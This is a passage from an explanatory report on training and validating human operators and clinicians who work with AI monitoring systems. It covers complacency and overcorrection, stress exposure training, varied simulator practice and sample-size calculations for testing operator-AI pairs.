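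Language models may also need a stronger remedy than the Berlin aid did. *Augmentation or erosion* raises the possibility that fluent, assured prose conveys more confidence than the content deserves, but reports that no study was found that tested this directly. A trial would settle much more than the existing ones if it randomly assigned clinicians to a lecture, a lecture with practice on wrong AI advice, or neither, then gave them all the same wrong advice and compared them with an unaided group.

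### Overcorrection

Overcorrection, the opposite of complacency, means checking or rejecting the AI's output more than its actual reliability warrants. Training based on failures could easily cause it, since such training is meant to make people more suspicious.

Extra checking is worthwhile only if a miss is costly enough. In the 2008 experiment, people who had encountered misses opened 4.6 more readings a minute than the others. Suppose training had the same effect on the operator in the running example, and the effect lasted ten years. The operator would make about 4.4 million extra checks, and the AI would miss one event in that time. If each check took two seconds and an hour of the operator's time cost $60, the extra checks would cost about $150,000. If they raised the chance of catching the miss from 20% to 82%, as in the experiment, they would pay for themselves if a miss did more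 than about $240,000 of damage. They would therefore make sense at a plant where a miss costs $10 million, but not at one where it costs $52,000. Real control rooms keep many readings in view, so the true cost of extra checking might be much lower.

Rejecting correct output is the more obvious danger. It may happen partly because people expect machines to be perfect. *Decision-making efficiency with aided information*, a 2025 paper, describes this expectation as a reason that people often underestimate an imperfect aid, since they give each error too much weight. It also cites a rough threshold of 70–75% reliability, below which an aid may be worse than none. The three-hour training schedule in the earlier example falls inside that range, with ten errors in 38 checks, or 74% correct. A trainee who assumed the AI was this unreliable in real use could reasonably decide to ignore it altogether.

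*Human-AI Collaboration in Healthcare*, a review of 57 studies, found reports that clinicians' trust in AI collapsed after they saw it make errors, even though it was performing within its expected limits. Medical Economics reported in August 2026 that the tendency to override algorithms is strongest among highly trained experts, including physicians. It also described evidence that adding a person to double-check the AI made results worse where AI alone did better than people. Overcorrecting for an AI's errors therefore does the most harm with the best systems, which are also the ones whose rare failures call for training.

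A comparison of military cadets with the public seems at first to show that training can prevent the problem. In *What is Human in Judgment?*, Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026) had 236 cadets at the US Military Academy at West Point identify aircraft as friendly or hostile from three features of their shape. The cadets had seven or ten seconds for each of ten aircraft. After answering, they usually received advice, supposedly from an AI or a human analyst, and could change their answer. The comparison group was 702 people from nine countries, all 25 or younger with some university education, who had done the same task in an earlier survey.

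| Easier trials with AI advice | Cadets | Public |
|---|---|---|
| Switched to a wrong answer on the AI's advice | 3.9% | 9.0% |
| Did not switch when the AI's advice was correct | 44.4% | 45.1% |

The first row is a share of all these trials, including those where the advice was right. When the advice was wrong, cadets followed it an estimated 8.3% of the time and the public 18.2%, after adjusting for differences such as age and knowledge of AI. Kahn and colleagues interpret the second row as aversion to algorithms. On that reading, the cadets were better than the public at resisting wrong advice and no worse at accepting right advice.

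The second row probably can't support that conclusion. It is based on 516 trials by cadets, which is close to the total number of easier trials in which they received AI advice, so it seems to include trials where the advice matched the cadet's own answer. If so, a cadet who answered correctly, received matching advice and kept the answer would count as having rejected correct advice. The 44% would then greatly overstate distrust in both groups and could hide a difference between them.

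The cadets' response to the adviser's description is better evidence that they were discriminating. They changed their answers in 8.5% of cases when the adviser was described as extensively tested and in 4.6% when it was described as still in testing. The public changed their answers about equally often under the two descriptions, at 11.7% and 11.4%.

It is unclear whether West Point's training explains why the cadets followed wrong advice less often than the public. Nobody assigned people to the academy at random, and the public answered in 2022, three years before the cadets. The cadets also identified 77% of aircraft correctly in practice rounds, while the public identified 52%, little better than chance, and people who can't tell the aircraft apart have good reason to take advice. The difference in following wrong advice remained after adjustment for practice scores, but five practice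 rounds measure skill only roughly. The experiment didn't test omission errors. The cadets' AI education also covered the technology and its responsible use in general, so the result is only weak evidence about training with injected failures.

The Berlin experiments are still the better guide for that, and they suggest a way to limit overcorrection. After an early failure, a run of about 20 correct diagnoses restored people's trust without reducing their checking. An instructor could end a course with a similar run and tell trainees how often the AI really fails. Trainees' scores should include the correct diagnoses they reject as well as the wrong ones they accept, since someone who rejected every diagnosis would otherwise get a perfect score.

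## Training operators to work under pressure

The students in the Berlin experiments were busy but not frightened. Operators in a real plant who face a failure that the AI has missed need three abilities, and practicing one doesn't necessarily improve the others. They must know the procedure, such as how to start a standby pump. They must carry it out under stress, with alarms sounding and a manager on the phone. They must also cope with the unexpected, which here means working out that the pump needs starting although the AI has raised no alert.

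Ordinary training mostly teaches procedures. Zakay and Wooler found in 1984 that training in normal conditions improved people's decisions in those conditions but not under time pressure, as Driskell and Johnston note in *Stress Exposure Training*.

### The Vincennes and stress exposure training

On July 3, 1988, the US Navy cruiser USS Vincennes was fighting Iranian gunboats in the Persian Gulf when its crew mistook an Iranian airliner for an attacking fighter and shot it down, killing all 290 people aboard. The ship's combat system had correctly tracked the aircraft as climbing, but crew members under pressure reported that it was descending. This was almost the reverse of an AI miss, in which the equipment makes the error. The Navy responded with a research program called Tactical Decision Making Under Stress, which developed training and displays for combat teams.

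Stress exposure training came out of that program. Driskell and Johnston adapted it from stress inoculation training, a treatment for phobias that dates from the early 1970s. It has three phases:

1. **Information.** The instructor explains what trainees will feel, what will happen around them and what they can do about it. People often take a pounding heart as a sign of catastrophe, and worrying about it distracts them from the task.
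2. **Skills.** Trainees learn whatever the job requires under stress, such as refocusing after a distraction or deciding which task comes first.
3. **Graded practice.** Trainees use these skills in a simulation that gradually becomes more stressful.

Not every technique available for the skills phase suits an operator who has to check an AI. One technique is overlearning, which means continuing to practice a task well after first getting it right. In one experiment, soldiers who overlearned how to disassemble and assemble a machine gun made 65% fewer errors eight weeks later than a control group. *Simulation and Training for Stress Environments* (Driskell and Mullen, 1995) reports that, across studies, the advantage fades after about five or six weeks, though more slowly for physical tasks, and recommends more practice every three or four weeks. But overlearning can also lead people to repeat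 a response when it is no longer right, so it is better for teaching operators how to start the standby pump than for teaching them to decide whether to start it.

Relaxation training reliably makes people feel less anxious, but Driskell and Mullen caution that its effect on performance is unclear. Practicing two tasks together is more promising. Even extensive practice on each task separately doesn't seem to make people better at doing both at once. Operators should therefore practice checking the AI while they do their other work, since competing tasks reduced checking in the experiments on complacency.

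The advice on making decisions is harder to apply. Johnston, Driskell and Salas found that people trained to consider few options, search quickly and decide fast did better on a realistic task than people trained to weigh every alternative. The faster method makes sense when there is no time for a full analysis, but an operator who considers only one or two explanations will probably start with the AI's. A compromise would be to teach operators one quick check that could prove the AI wrong, such as comparing the flow with the pump's motor current.

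### How well training under stress works

*The Effect of Stress Inoculation Training on Anxiety and Performance* (Saunders, Driskell and colleagues, 1996) combined the controlled studies of stress inoculation training, the older clinical method. Across these studies, the training reduced anxiety and improved performance under stress, and it did not need a highly experienced trainer. However, most of the studies compared trainees with people who received no attention at all, so some of the benefit may have come from the attention. Many also dealt with problems such as fear of public speaking.

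*Pressure Training for Performance Domains* (Low, Sandercock and colleagues, 2020) tests the third phase more closely. It combined 14 studies, ten in sport and four in police work, with 394 participants in total. Where a study had several groups, it compared people who practiced under pressure with people who practiced the same skill without it, so extra practice can't easily explain the difference. Without one outlier, the average effect was 0.67 standard deviations, so the average person trained under pressure would do better than about 75% of the comparison group. The reported confidence interval, 0.43 to 1.12, is oddly lopsided for the method used, and one end may be a misprint.

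Exposure to pressure without practice doesn't seem to be enough. In one of the studies, dart players who had practiced under pressure kept up their performance in a test under pressure, while players who had only been exposed to pressure got worse.

An effect of 0.67 is encouraging, but throwing darts and shooting at an armed opponent are unlike noticing a subtle fault on a screen. Only one of the 14 studies tested people again after a delay. The evidence doesn't seem to have grown much since, because *Performance Under Pressure in Sport*, a position statement from an Australian sports science body, still relies on the same 14. *Effects of psychological skills training on self-control, perceived physical self-defense capacity*, a trial with wrestlers, cites a meta-analysis of psychological skills training more broadly, in which the benefits became less consistent when the analysis was limited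 to the better studies.

Information alone has a smaller effect. *Effectiveness of stress arousal reappraisal and stress-is-enhancing mindset interventions on task performance* (Bosshard and Gomez, 2024) combined randomized trials that taught people that stress can be useful. Performance improved by 0.23 standard deviations, enough to move an average person ahead of about 59% of an untrained group. The gain is modest, but teaching such a lesson requires few resources.

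The Navy program never fully validated the complete three-phase method. Driskell, Johnston and Salas did test a brief version, in which some people trained with noise and others with time pressure. The training reduced stress and improved performance, and the benefits lasted when the researchers swapped the two stressors. In a second experiment, the benefits also carried over to a new task. This transfer matters for AI failures because an instructor can't predict exactly what else will be going wrong during one.

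*Combining stress inoculation with virtual reality simulation training of malignant hyperthermia* describes a medical trial of training for a rare and dangerous reaction to anesthetics. The trial provides more evidence about how trainees felt than how they performed. In the final test, stress rose among those who had practiced only the emergency but not among those who had also received stress exposure training. The two groups did not differ in how competent they felt.

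### Adding stress too early

The main objection to stressful training is that people learn badly when they are overwhelmed. *Crawl, walk, run*, a paper on military training, reviews evidence that intense stress can impair memory, judgment and fine motor skills. Trainees who lack the skills to cope may also lose confidence. *Stress-Activity Mapping*, which is about police work, reports that people first learn a skill best under low stress.

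There is a good argument against putting a new operator straight into an alarm flood, and stress exposure training avoids this by leaving the stressors until last. Driskell and Johnston cite a 1986 study by Friedland and Keinan that supports learning the basics in a simple setting before adding complexity. They also cite evidence that stress training works only if trainees experience some success, so an instructor who includes a miss that nobody could catch may do more harm than good. However, Low and colleagues found that both novices and experienced people benefited from training under pressure, so instructors needn't wait until trainees are experts to add it.

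Trainers can create pressure by attaching real consequences to performance, which, according to Low and colleagues, seems to make people more anxious than a harder task does. Researchers have used money, forfeits and evaluation by a coach as consequences. For operators, the easiest equivalent would be to have a manager watch the session, but trainees who are being judged may hide their confusion instead of learning from it. Airlines may already have this problem. According to Halldale's *Preparing Pilots for Pressure* (2026), the training consultant Michael Varney argues that many programs meant to develop pilots have drifted toward assessing them. Varney sells an alternative to these programs, so the airlines might describe them differently.

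### Rehearsed emergencies and unexpected ones

An operator can be calm and well drilled and still fail to recognize an emergency. In 2013, Steve Casner, Richard Geven and Kent Williams published an experiment that tested 18 active Boeing 747 pilots in a realistic simulator on stalls, engine failures and wind shear (a sudden change in the wind). All 18 responded correctly when these emergencies happened as they do in training. When the same emergencies came unannounced and in unfamiliar forms, the pilots often struggled or made critical errors, according to the Human Factors and Ergonomics Society's *How prepared is your pilot to deal with an emergency?* (2015).

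An airline that tested its pilots only on the rehearsed versions would have seen perfect scores and concluded that they had nothing left to learn. Geven's explanation for the errors was that pilots practice responding to emergencies but not recognizing them in their many forms, and that "people don't just have these recognition skills."

Casner and colleagues recommended more varied and surprising practice but hadn't tested it. Landman and colleagues tested it in 2018 with 20 airline pilots in a simulator of a light twin-propeller aircraft that was largely unfamiliar to them. Each pilot flew 14 short practice runs, about half an hour in total, with either an engine failure or a rudder failure.

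Ten pilots repeated nearly identical runs, knowing what would fail and how to respond. The other ten knew only that something would go wrong, and learned what it was after the first run of each pair. Their runs alternated between the two kinds of failure, and the timing, the wind and the side that failed often changed.

The main test combined the two failures at a new airport. The right engine gradually lost power, and later the rudder lost most of its effect. Power from the good engine then tended to roll and turn the aircraft, and below about 80 knots the controls could not fully counteract this. A pilot who kept too much power on while slowing down to land would lose control.

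| Result in the main test | Predictable practice | Unpredictable, varied practice |
|---|---|---|
| Landed on the runway | 2 of 10 | 9 of 10 |
| Landed somewhere else | 4 of 10 | 1 of 10 |
| Lost control in the air | 4 of 10 | 0 of 10 |
| Average throttle on the good engine at 80 knots | 56% | 19% |
| Average surprise rating, from 1 to 5 | 3.1 | 2.5 |

This is a very large difference for half an hour of practice. The pilots with varied practice seem to have understood better what the faults would do to the aircraft, and they rated the events as easier to understand. They did not name the faults any faster.

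They had taken longer to identify most of the failures during practice, though, so a training manager who compared the two courses by how smoothly the sessions went would have chosen the wrong one.

Landman and colleagues also gave both groups an unrelated surprise, in which the airspeed indicator gradually began to read too low. The pilots with varied practice took an average of 118 seconds to identify the problem, and the others took 136, a difference that could easily be due to chance. So there is no good evidence that varied practice taught a general skill of handling surprises. It taught pilots about uneven engine power, and they could apply that knowledge in a new situation. This resembles the Berlin result that people who had experienced misses did not check diagnoses any more carefully.

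*A narrative review of the interconnection between pilot acute stress, startle* suggests that varied, unexpected scenarios might also weaken the fear that intensifies a startle. The pilots with varied practice reported slightly less startle in the main test, but the difference was not statistically significant.

The test came soon after the practice, so the experiment can't show how long the benefit lasts. The researchers also changed unpredictability and variety together, and didn't deliberately add stress. Shortly before the results came out, Landman told PsyPost (2018) that it was still unclear whether training has to surprise or stress pilots, and how much. The experiment is good evidence for unpredictable and varied practice, but it doesn't show whether training also needs to be stressful.

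### One AI miss in three phases

An instructor could combine these findings to train operators for a miss, one of the faults listed earlier. Suppose a pump bearing fails and the flow of cooling water falls, but the AI raises no alert. The operator has to notice this and start a standby pump, which takes four minutes.

In the information phase, the instructor tells trainees that the AI catches about 19 out of 20 events and shows them a recording of one it missed. The instructor warns them that their first instinct will be to believe the screen, so when it looks normal, they may feel sure that the flow gauge is broken. They also learn a quick way to check the gauge against the motor current.

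The skills phase has no deadline. Trainees look for falling flow on the gauges while the AI gives no alert. Sometimes the flow drops quickly, sometimes slowly, sometimes at a different pump, and often not at all. Trainees say each reading aloud, because some of the Berlin students opened the right readings without taking them in. They practice starting the standby pump until they can do it without thinking. Then they do all of this while keeping the shift log.

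In the practice phase, the same miss gets harder to catch and more stressful:

| Step | Time before damage | What else is happening | What trainees know |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 30 minutes | Nothing | A miss is coming |
| 2 | 20 minutes | Routine maintenance requests | A miss may come |
| 3 | 12 minutes | Phone calls and a few unrelated alarms | Something may go wrong |
| 4 | 8 minutes | An alarm flood from another unit | Nothing, after a quiet hour |

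At the last step, an operator has four minutes to notice the fault and work out what it is. Trainees move up only after they have caught a fault that the monitor missed at the current step, which gives them the success that stress training seems to require. The pump and the rate of the fall should change from step to step, or trainees will learn to watch only one gauge.

Two pieces of good advice conflict in this plan. Driskell and Johnston want trainees to know as much as possible about what is coming, because uncertainty adds to stress. But Casner and Landman's experiments suggest that trainees who know exactly what is coming don't learn to recognize it. The best compromise is probably to tell trainees which errors the AI makes and how stress feels, but not when an error will happen or which one. Even then, trainees will be expecting misses by the fourth step, so that step can't show how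 they would react to a first failure.

### Debriefing

A debriefing is a guided discussion after the exercise. *The Effect of Expertise during Simulated Flight Emergencies on the Autonomic Response* describes its purpose as getting trainees to reflect and uncovering how they approached the problem. The score alone can't do this. Suppose two operators both start the standby pump after six minutes. One noticed the flow gauge, while the other happened to phone a field worker who mentioned a noise. They need different advice even though their results are the same.

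When the AI has missed a fault, the instructor should first ask what the operator believed at several moments, then replay the session with the true state of the plant. Operators who see the replay first will find it hard to remember how convincing the normal screen was. After the replay, the instructor can ask which reading would have changed the operator's mind, and whether the operator looked at it.

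Much of the evidence for feedback comes from experiments that combined it with something else. For example, the Berlin students who encountered misses in training also got feedback on them, so nobody can tell how much the feedback contributed.

*Rapid Cycle Deliberate Practice Training for Simulated Cardiopulmonary Resuscitation in Resident Education* tested the timing of feedback more directly. It compared a method in which instructors stop trainees to correct them, then have them try again, with immersive simulation, in which discussion usually waits until the end. After training, both groups of doctors expected less stress from future resuscitations and rated the two methods as about equally effective. Doctors who trained with the stop-and-repeat method reported less stress as team members, though not as leaders. These were the doctors' own ratings, so they don't show which method leads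 to better resuscitation. In training for AI misses, interruptions make sense in the skills phase, but they would give away the answer in an unannounced exercise.

### Challenging a colleague or a system

Operators often work in pairs or teams, where one can notice what another has missed, but stress makes this less likely. In 1978, United Airlines Flight 173 ran out of fuel and crashed near Portland, Oregon, while its captain was preoccupied with a landing gear fault. Investigators concluded that the first officer and flight engineer had failed to monitor him properly. Airlines have since trained crews to share information, monitor one another and speak up. Hospitals have copied this approach, known as crew resource management.

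Driskell, Salas and Johnston found a similar narrowing in an experiment with three-person teams. Under stress, members thought less about the team and more about their own tasks, and teams whose members did this performed worse. In a follow-up, some teams learned how stress affects teamwork, practiced giving each other feedback, then rehearsed in a realistic simulation. The trained teams kept a broader view and performed better under stress than untrained teams.

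Fear of speaking up is less of a problem with an AI than with a captain, because software has no rank and takes no offense. But a captain who is asked "are you sure?" may look again, while a monitoring system will usually keep displaying the same diagnosis, so the operator has to know enough about the process to find the evidence elsewhere.

An experiment with ten two-person airline crews supports this. In *Investigating Flight Crew Recovery Capabilities from System Failures* (Mohrmann, Lemmers and Stoop, 2014), pilots flew an Airbus A330 simulator across the Atlantic without being told what the study was about. One of the aircraft's two fuel computers was already out of service. When the automatic fuel management failed, it obscured a leak of 1.5 kilograms a second, and the crews had to work out themselves where the fuel was going. Crews that knew the fuel system and its procedures better,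 and whose trust in the automation was appropriate, generally performed better. The study had only ten crews and didn't compare training methods, so it can't show that teaching pilots more about the system would have helped, but such teaching is a plausible place to start.

A second operator helps less if both rely on the same screen. Two operators who each independently catch half of the AI's misses will together catch 75% of them, but if both look only when the AI alerts them, they may miss the same events. A crew exercise should therefore have one person check the gauges without looking at the AI's output and practice saying "the flow is falling and the screen doesn't show it". The two should then swap roles, so that both practice making such a remark and taking it seriously.

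### A proposal for clinicians who use AI

A group that includes eye specialists and members of Lufthansa's flight safety department wants to bring this kind of training into hospitals. Their paper, *Flight rules for clinical AI* (Ong, Merle and colleagues, 2026), proposes simulations in which the AI fails, so that clinicians learn when to trust, question or override it. It also proposes structured debriefings, regular work without AI, and unannounced "surprise breaks" in which the AI is unavailable. Under the proposals, trainee doctors might not get access to AI until they have basic clinical skills.

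European pilots must complete 48 hours of simulator training every three years, while comparable exercises in medicine are often ad hoc. Eye surgeons, for example, sometimes hold drills for a rare complication in which the gel inside the eye escapes.

Ong and colleagues argue for their proposal by analogy and did not run a trial. The best-supported part is practice with AI failures, but the most direct trials, the Berlin ones, tested only students. Landman's experiment supports making the scenarios varied and unpredictable, though only for pilots and only over a single session. Some of the evidence for debriefing comes from studies that tested feedback as one part of a larger package.

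Ong and colleagues cite a study of endoscopists who regularly used AI to find precancerous growths during colonoscopies. After they had become used to the AI, their detection rate without it was 6 percentage points lower than before. This suggests that skills may fade, but the study didn't test whether regular practice without AI would preserve them.

The comparison with aviation is also weakest where AI is most likely to mislead. An automatic landing system has certified limits, such as a maximum crosswind, beyond which pilots may not use it. Ong and colleagues acknowledge that language models have no such clear limits and can be confidently wrong.

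Switching the AI off without warning would show whether clinicians can manage on their own, but not whether they would notice an error by the AI, because everyone can tell when it is off. Hospitals would need to practice for both outages and errors.

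## Validating the operator and the AI together under stress

Hospitals and plants that train operators for AI errors still need to validate the operator and the AI together, by testing whether the pair achieves the required result in realistic conditions. Testing the AI and the operator separately is easier, but it doesn't show whether they can achieve that result together.

### Why the pair needs its own test

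Engineers can test an AI alone by running it on data and counting its errors, as the Philadelphia team did when they hid the alerts from staff. An instructor can test an operator alone by switching the AI off. Suppose the AI in the running example catches 95% of events and an operator working without it catches 80%. If their misses were independent, the two together would miss only 1%.

But an operator who relies on the AI may catch only 20% of the events it misses, like the Berlin students who had received only a warning. The pair then misses 4% of all events. If the operator also dismisses one in ten real alerts after years of false alarms, the pair misses 13.5%, more than the 5% the AI misses alone.

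In *Why are people's decisions sometimes worse with computer support?*, Alberdi, Strigini and colleagues (2009) argued that a person and a computer aid form one system, with its own rates of misses and false alarms. They had studied software that marks possible cancers on mammograms. Earlier studies had found that it helped on average or made no difference. Alberdi and colleagues found that it reduced some readers' errors on some cases but increased other errors, a harm that the averages did not show.

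The harm could occur even when readers distrusted the software, so complacency need not be the cause. A more sensitive aid usually produces more false prompts, and a reader who has to rule out each one has less time to search the rest of the image. Readers may also stop reporting unmarked borderline signs that they would have reported without the software.

When operators are tested with the AI switched on, their scores may reflect the AI's ability rather than their own. In *Measuring the Human Contribution When AI Is Allowed*, Peh, Dodgson and colleagues (2026) analyze tests of how well people work with an AI assistant. They use the term "AI floor" for the success rate of someone who simply hands in the AI's answer. If the floor is c and a candidate's chance of success is P, a question gives only 1 − c/P of the information about the candidate that it would give without a floor. With a floor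 of 80% and a 90% chance of success, this fraction is one-ninth.

The easiest strategy in a monitoring test is to obey every alert and otherwise do nothing. It would score 80% on the three-hour training schedule described earlier, because the AI handled 24 of the 30 events correctly. Only the other six events show much about whether the operator checks the AI.

Even a realistic test of people using an AI may show only whether they can operate it. *Usability Evaluation of a Central Monitoring System with AI-Based Cardiac Arrest Prediction* reports on 22 nurses who used an AI monitor in a simulated intensive care unit. They completed 90% of the tasks, which met the goal. But only 45% managed to set a severity limit, because the button was hard to see, and success on the critical tasks ranged from 73% to 100%. A hospital should know these results before it buys the monitor, although they don't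 show whether nurses would notice a cardiac arrest that it failed to predict.

### How the nuclear industry tests a control room

Nuclear power has a well-developed method, called integrated system validation, that uses performance tests to show whether equipment, software and crew together meet the plant's requirements. *Integrated System Validation* (O'Hara, Stubler and colleagues, 1997) described the method for the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which includes it in its review guide, NUREG-0711. The guide's current revision dates from 2012, before today's AI monitoring systems, but O'Hara, Fleger and colleagues (2026) still refer to it for detailed review procedures, and most of its advice would suit an AI.

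The validation team starts by choosing a sample of scenarios, since nobody can test every situation. The sample has to cover plant conditions from normal running to accidents and failed instruments, and the range of tasks that people do, including monitoring important automatic systems. Some scenarios should include known sources of trouble, such as fatigue, noise or a burst of signals after a long quiet period.

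Other scenarios should go beyond the written procedures. In the NRC's example, a steam generator tube breaks, and the radiation monitors that would normally reveal it have failed. The crew can infer the break only from slight changes in pressure and level, which could have other causes. An operator facing a wrong diagnosis from an AI has a similar problem. The NRC also warns against choosing too many scenarios that are easy to run, follow the textbook or will probably end well.

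The participants should be licensed operators who will do the job, not instructors or engineers. They should resemble the whole workforce in experience and age, and the team shouldn't pick the best crews or reuse people from earlier tests. Participants should train until their performance levels off, but not on the test scenarios.

The testers must not have worked on the design. They follow a script even when playing a field worker on the phone, because a tester who hopes for a good result may give hints without meaning to.

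Before the test, the team writes down each measure, the result it will accept and the reason for that limit. For example, an engineering analysis might show that a pump has to start within eight minutes. Where no such analysis exists, the team can base the limit on the performance of an existing control room or on expert judgment. It also decides which measures determine whether the design passes and which only help explain the result. Setting the limits in advance helps keep the team from relaxing them after seeing the results. The team then tries out the procedure in a pilot run with other participants.

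Any result outside its limit counts as a discrepancy. The team must resolve discrepancies on pass-or-fail measures before accepting the design. For other discrepancies, it considers the effect on safety, including whether several small problems add up to a serious one. After making a correction, the team normally repeats the test that revealed the problem to check that the correction works and hasn't caused a new problem.

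The NRC's *Development of Scalable Human Factors Engineering Review Plans* (2026) lets reviewers look harder at designs that are new or matter more for safety, according to the American Nuclear Society's *The human factor in licensing and operating the next generation*. An AI that diagnoses faults would probably meet both criteria.

### Too few crews, too late

The method's main weakness is that it tests so few crews. In December 2014, three crews each spent a week on seven scenarios to validate the control room for South Korea's Shin Hanul 1 and 2 reactors, according to *Human Factors Validation of Nuclear Power Plant Control Room Designs and Modifications* (2017), a collection of workshop papers from the OECD's Nuclear Energy Agency. Even if all three crews pass a scenario, the true failure rate could be as high as 63% at 95% confidence. Adding scenarios helps little with AI errors, because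 a crew that has seen one AI error will expect another.

In one of those papers, the engineer Nathan Lau explained that crews are always in demand elsewhere and that companies rarely choose them strictly at random. He also noted that nobody has a formal way to calculate what share of possible scenarios a sample covers. Scores may depend on which experts give them, since some are more averse to risk than others. The Spanish company Tecnatom added that validation comes so late in a project that serious problems are very hard to correct.

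One response to the shortage is to test students on simplified tasks, as the NRC did in research described in *Novices as models of expert operators*. However, researchers dispute how well students represent professionals.

Testing can also start earlier. In NEA's *Multi-Stage Validation of Nuclear Power Plant Control Room Designs and Modifications* (2019), specialists recommend validating the design concept first, then its subsystems, then the complete control room, and finally its performance in use. They had planned to pool data from all stages, but outside experts doubted that this was sound, so they now recommend combining each stage's conclusions instead. *Measurement sufficiency versus completeness* similarly argues for early evaluations, which can support a safety case (a structured argument that a design is safe enough).

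Early tests with a handful of operators would suit AI monitoring systems well, because engineers could find problems such as a hard-to-see button and fix them cheaply. But an operator who encounters an AI error in an early test is less useful in the final one, because they will already have experienced such an error.

### What to measure

Validation requires watching what operators do, not just asking whether they trust the AI. Raees and Papangelis (2026), in *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*, reviewed 22 studies that measured whether people accept an AI's correct advice and reject its wrong advice. They argue that trust ratings don't show this, since someone can have high trust in a system without being able to tell when it is wrong. Twenty of the studies used novices, so most of these measures still need to be tested on working operators.

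A validation of an AI monitoring system needs at least six measures:

| Measure | How to score it | How it can mislead |
|---|---|---|
| Detection | Share of operators who notice an event that the AI missed | An operator can open the right gauge without taking it in |
| Time to detect | Minutes from the start of the fault to the first correct report or action | The average leaves out people who never noticed |
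| Rejection of wrong advice | Share of wrong diagnoses that operators overrule | Someone who rejects everything scores 100% |
| Acceptance of right advice | Share of correct alerts and diagnoses that operators act on | Someone who accepts everything scores 100% |
| Situation awareness | Accuracy of answers about the state of the plant | A question about the flow gives the fault away |
| Workload | Operators' ratings, or their performance on a side task | A low rating may come from someone who hasn't noticed the problem |

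Combining acceptance of right advice and rejection of wrong advice into one score would hide whether an operator catches the AI's errors. If the AI's advice is right 95% of the time, an operator who always follows it will be right 95% of the time. Another operator might accept 97% of the right advice and reject 60% of the wrong advice, and score 95.2% overall. The scores are almost identical, but only the second operator could prevent an accident that the AI's advice would have caused.

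The most useful measure of response time is the share of operators who act before the deadline. If three operators notice a fault after two, three and four minutes and a fourth never does, the average of three minutes looks fine even though a quarter of the operators failed.

Most of the 22 studies had people answer first and then see the AI's advice, which shows whether the advice changed their minds. This works for X-rays but less well for monitoring. Asking operators for their own view of the flow before showing them the AI's would make them look at the gauge, and the test is supposed to show whether they look without prompting.

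Questions about situation awareness raise the same problem. The Berlin researchers avoided it by asking only at the end. A team that needs answers earlier could ask about several parts of the plant at regular intervals, so that a question about one pump doesn't stand out.

### Checking that the scenario was stressful

A scenario that looks stressful on paper may leave experienced operators calm. If they then catch the AI's error, the test shows only that they can do so when calm. The NRC's guide includes workload and physiological measures, but a team also needs to decide in advance what counts as enough stress.

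Because stress is partly subjective, the team has to ask operators about it. The team can also record heart rate, which doesn't rely on memory but rises with physical movement as well as stress. Comparing both measures with the same operator's levels during a quiet period earlier in the session removes some of the differences between people. If both rise by the amount the team set beforehand, the scenario was probably stressful.

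When the team measures stress matters more than which instrument it uses. An operator who notices a falling flow may feel a good deal of stress, while one who overlooks it has no reason to, so measurements taken after the fault begins could make it look as if stress improves detection. The pressure should come from something else, such as an alarm flood in another unit, and the team should measure the operator's stress before the AI's error. The outcome can also affect any ratings operators give at the end.

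If operators weren't stressed on average, the team should conclude that the scenario failed to test performance under stress, however well or badly they performed. Excluding only the calm operators would be a mistake, since some of them may have been calm because they were good at the job.

There are ethical limits on how much stress a test can create. Participants should agree beforehand to a demanding simulation in which the testers withhold some details, and be free to stop at any time. People with a heart condition may need to sit out. The testers should never make someone believe that a real patient or plant is in danger. That belief would be distressing, and the person might act on it outside the simulator, as happened with the Hawaii missile alert. Employers should promise not to use individual results for discipline, because operators who fear for their jobs can't consent freely.

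Operators who missed a simulated fault deserve an explanation the same day, but they may then describe it to colleagues who haven't taken the test. Using several versions of the fault helps, as does testing everyone at a site within a few days. No simulator can ethically reproduce the fear of dying in an explosion, so a validation covers only the level of stress that the test reached.

### How many operators a test needs

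An operator can experience a first failure only once in a test, so the sample size is the number of operators, not trials. Averaging over trials would be misleading, because the Berlin students who had received only a warning did far worse on the first miss than on the second.

Suppose every operator in a test catches the AI's miss. If their true failure rate were q, the chance that n operators would all succeed is (1 − q)ⁿ. Once that chance drops below 5%, the team can conclude with 95% confidence that the failure rate is lower than q. The number of operators needed is therefore

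n = ln(0.05) / ln(1 − q)

rounded up. Showing that the failure rate is below 5% takes 59 operators, and showing that it is below 1% takes 299.

Those numbers allow no failures. To allow one failure, the team needs 93 and 473 operators instead. The larger test is often worthwhile. If the true failure rate is only 1%, a test that requires 59 perfect results will reject the pair 45% of the time, while a test of 93 operators that allows one failure will reject it 24% of the time. The team has to choose between the two tests beforehand, because testing 34 more operators after seeing someone fail would give the pair a second chance and weaken the conclusion.

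A plant with 20 operators can't reach either number. Even if all 20 catch the AI's miss, the true failure rate could be as high as 14%. Several plants with the same AI could pool their results if their displays and procedures are similar. If operators work in pairs, each pair counts as one result, so 59 results require 118 people.

Comparing two groups takes even more people. For failure rates p₁ and p₂, each group needs about

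n = 7.85 × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²

The 7.85 gives an 80% chance of detecting a real difference at the usual 5% significance level. Detecting a fall from 10% to 5%, perhaps because of a new training course, takes about 430 operators per group, while detecting a fall from 80% to 18%, as in the Berlin experiment on misses, takes fewer than ten. Small experiments can therefore show that training prevents most failures in people who start out badly, but not whether one good course is better than another.

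### Behavior that changes with use

These calculations assume that an operator's failure rate stays the same, but it may change as the operator gets used to the AI. *Evaluating Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making over Repeated Algorithm Exposure* (Wang and Baiocchi, 2026) reviewed 274 randomized trials in which algorithms advised people. Only 51 (18.6%) dealt with changes in people's behavior over repeated use.

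Wang and Baiocchi separate three effects by comparing groups of people at the same date. Here is an invented example for the end of a trial's first year:

| Group | Correct decisions |
|---|---|
| Has never used the AI | 80% |
| Is using it for the first time | 90% |
| Has used it all year | 86% |
| Used it all year and has just lost it | 74% |

The immediate effect is the change when people first get the AI, here a gain of 10 percentage points. The habituation effect is the difference between long-term and first-time users, here a loss of 4 points. Adding them gives the overall effect of having the AI, a gain of 6 points. The skilling effect is the difference between people who have just lost the AI and people who never had it, here a loss of 6 points, which suggests that the former users' skills have faded. The endoscopists whose unaided detection rate fell after they got used to AI may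 be a real example of this loss, though that study was not a randomized trial.

A one-day trial would show only the 10-point gain. Knowing the separate effects also helps in choosing a remedy. If the AI helps at first but helps less as people keep using it, Wang and Baiocchi suggest regular refresher training, or showing its advice only where people are likely to benefit. If it does harm at first and then starts to help, people need practice before they use it on real cases.

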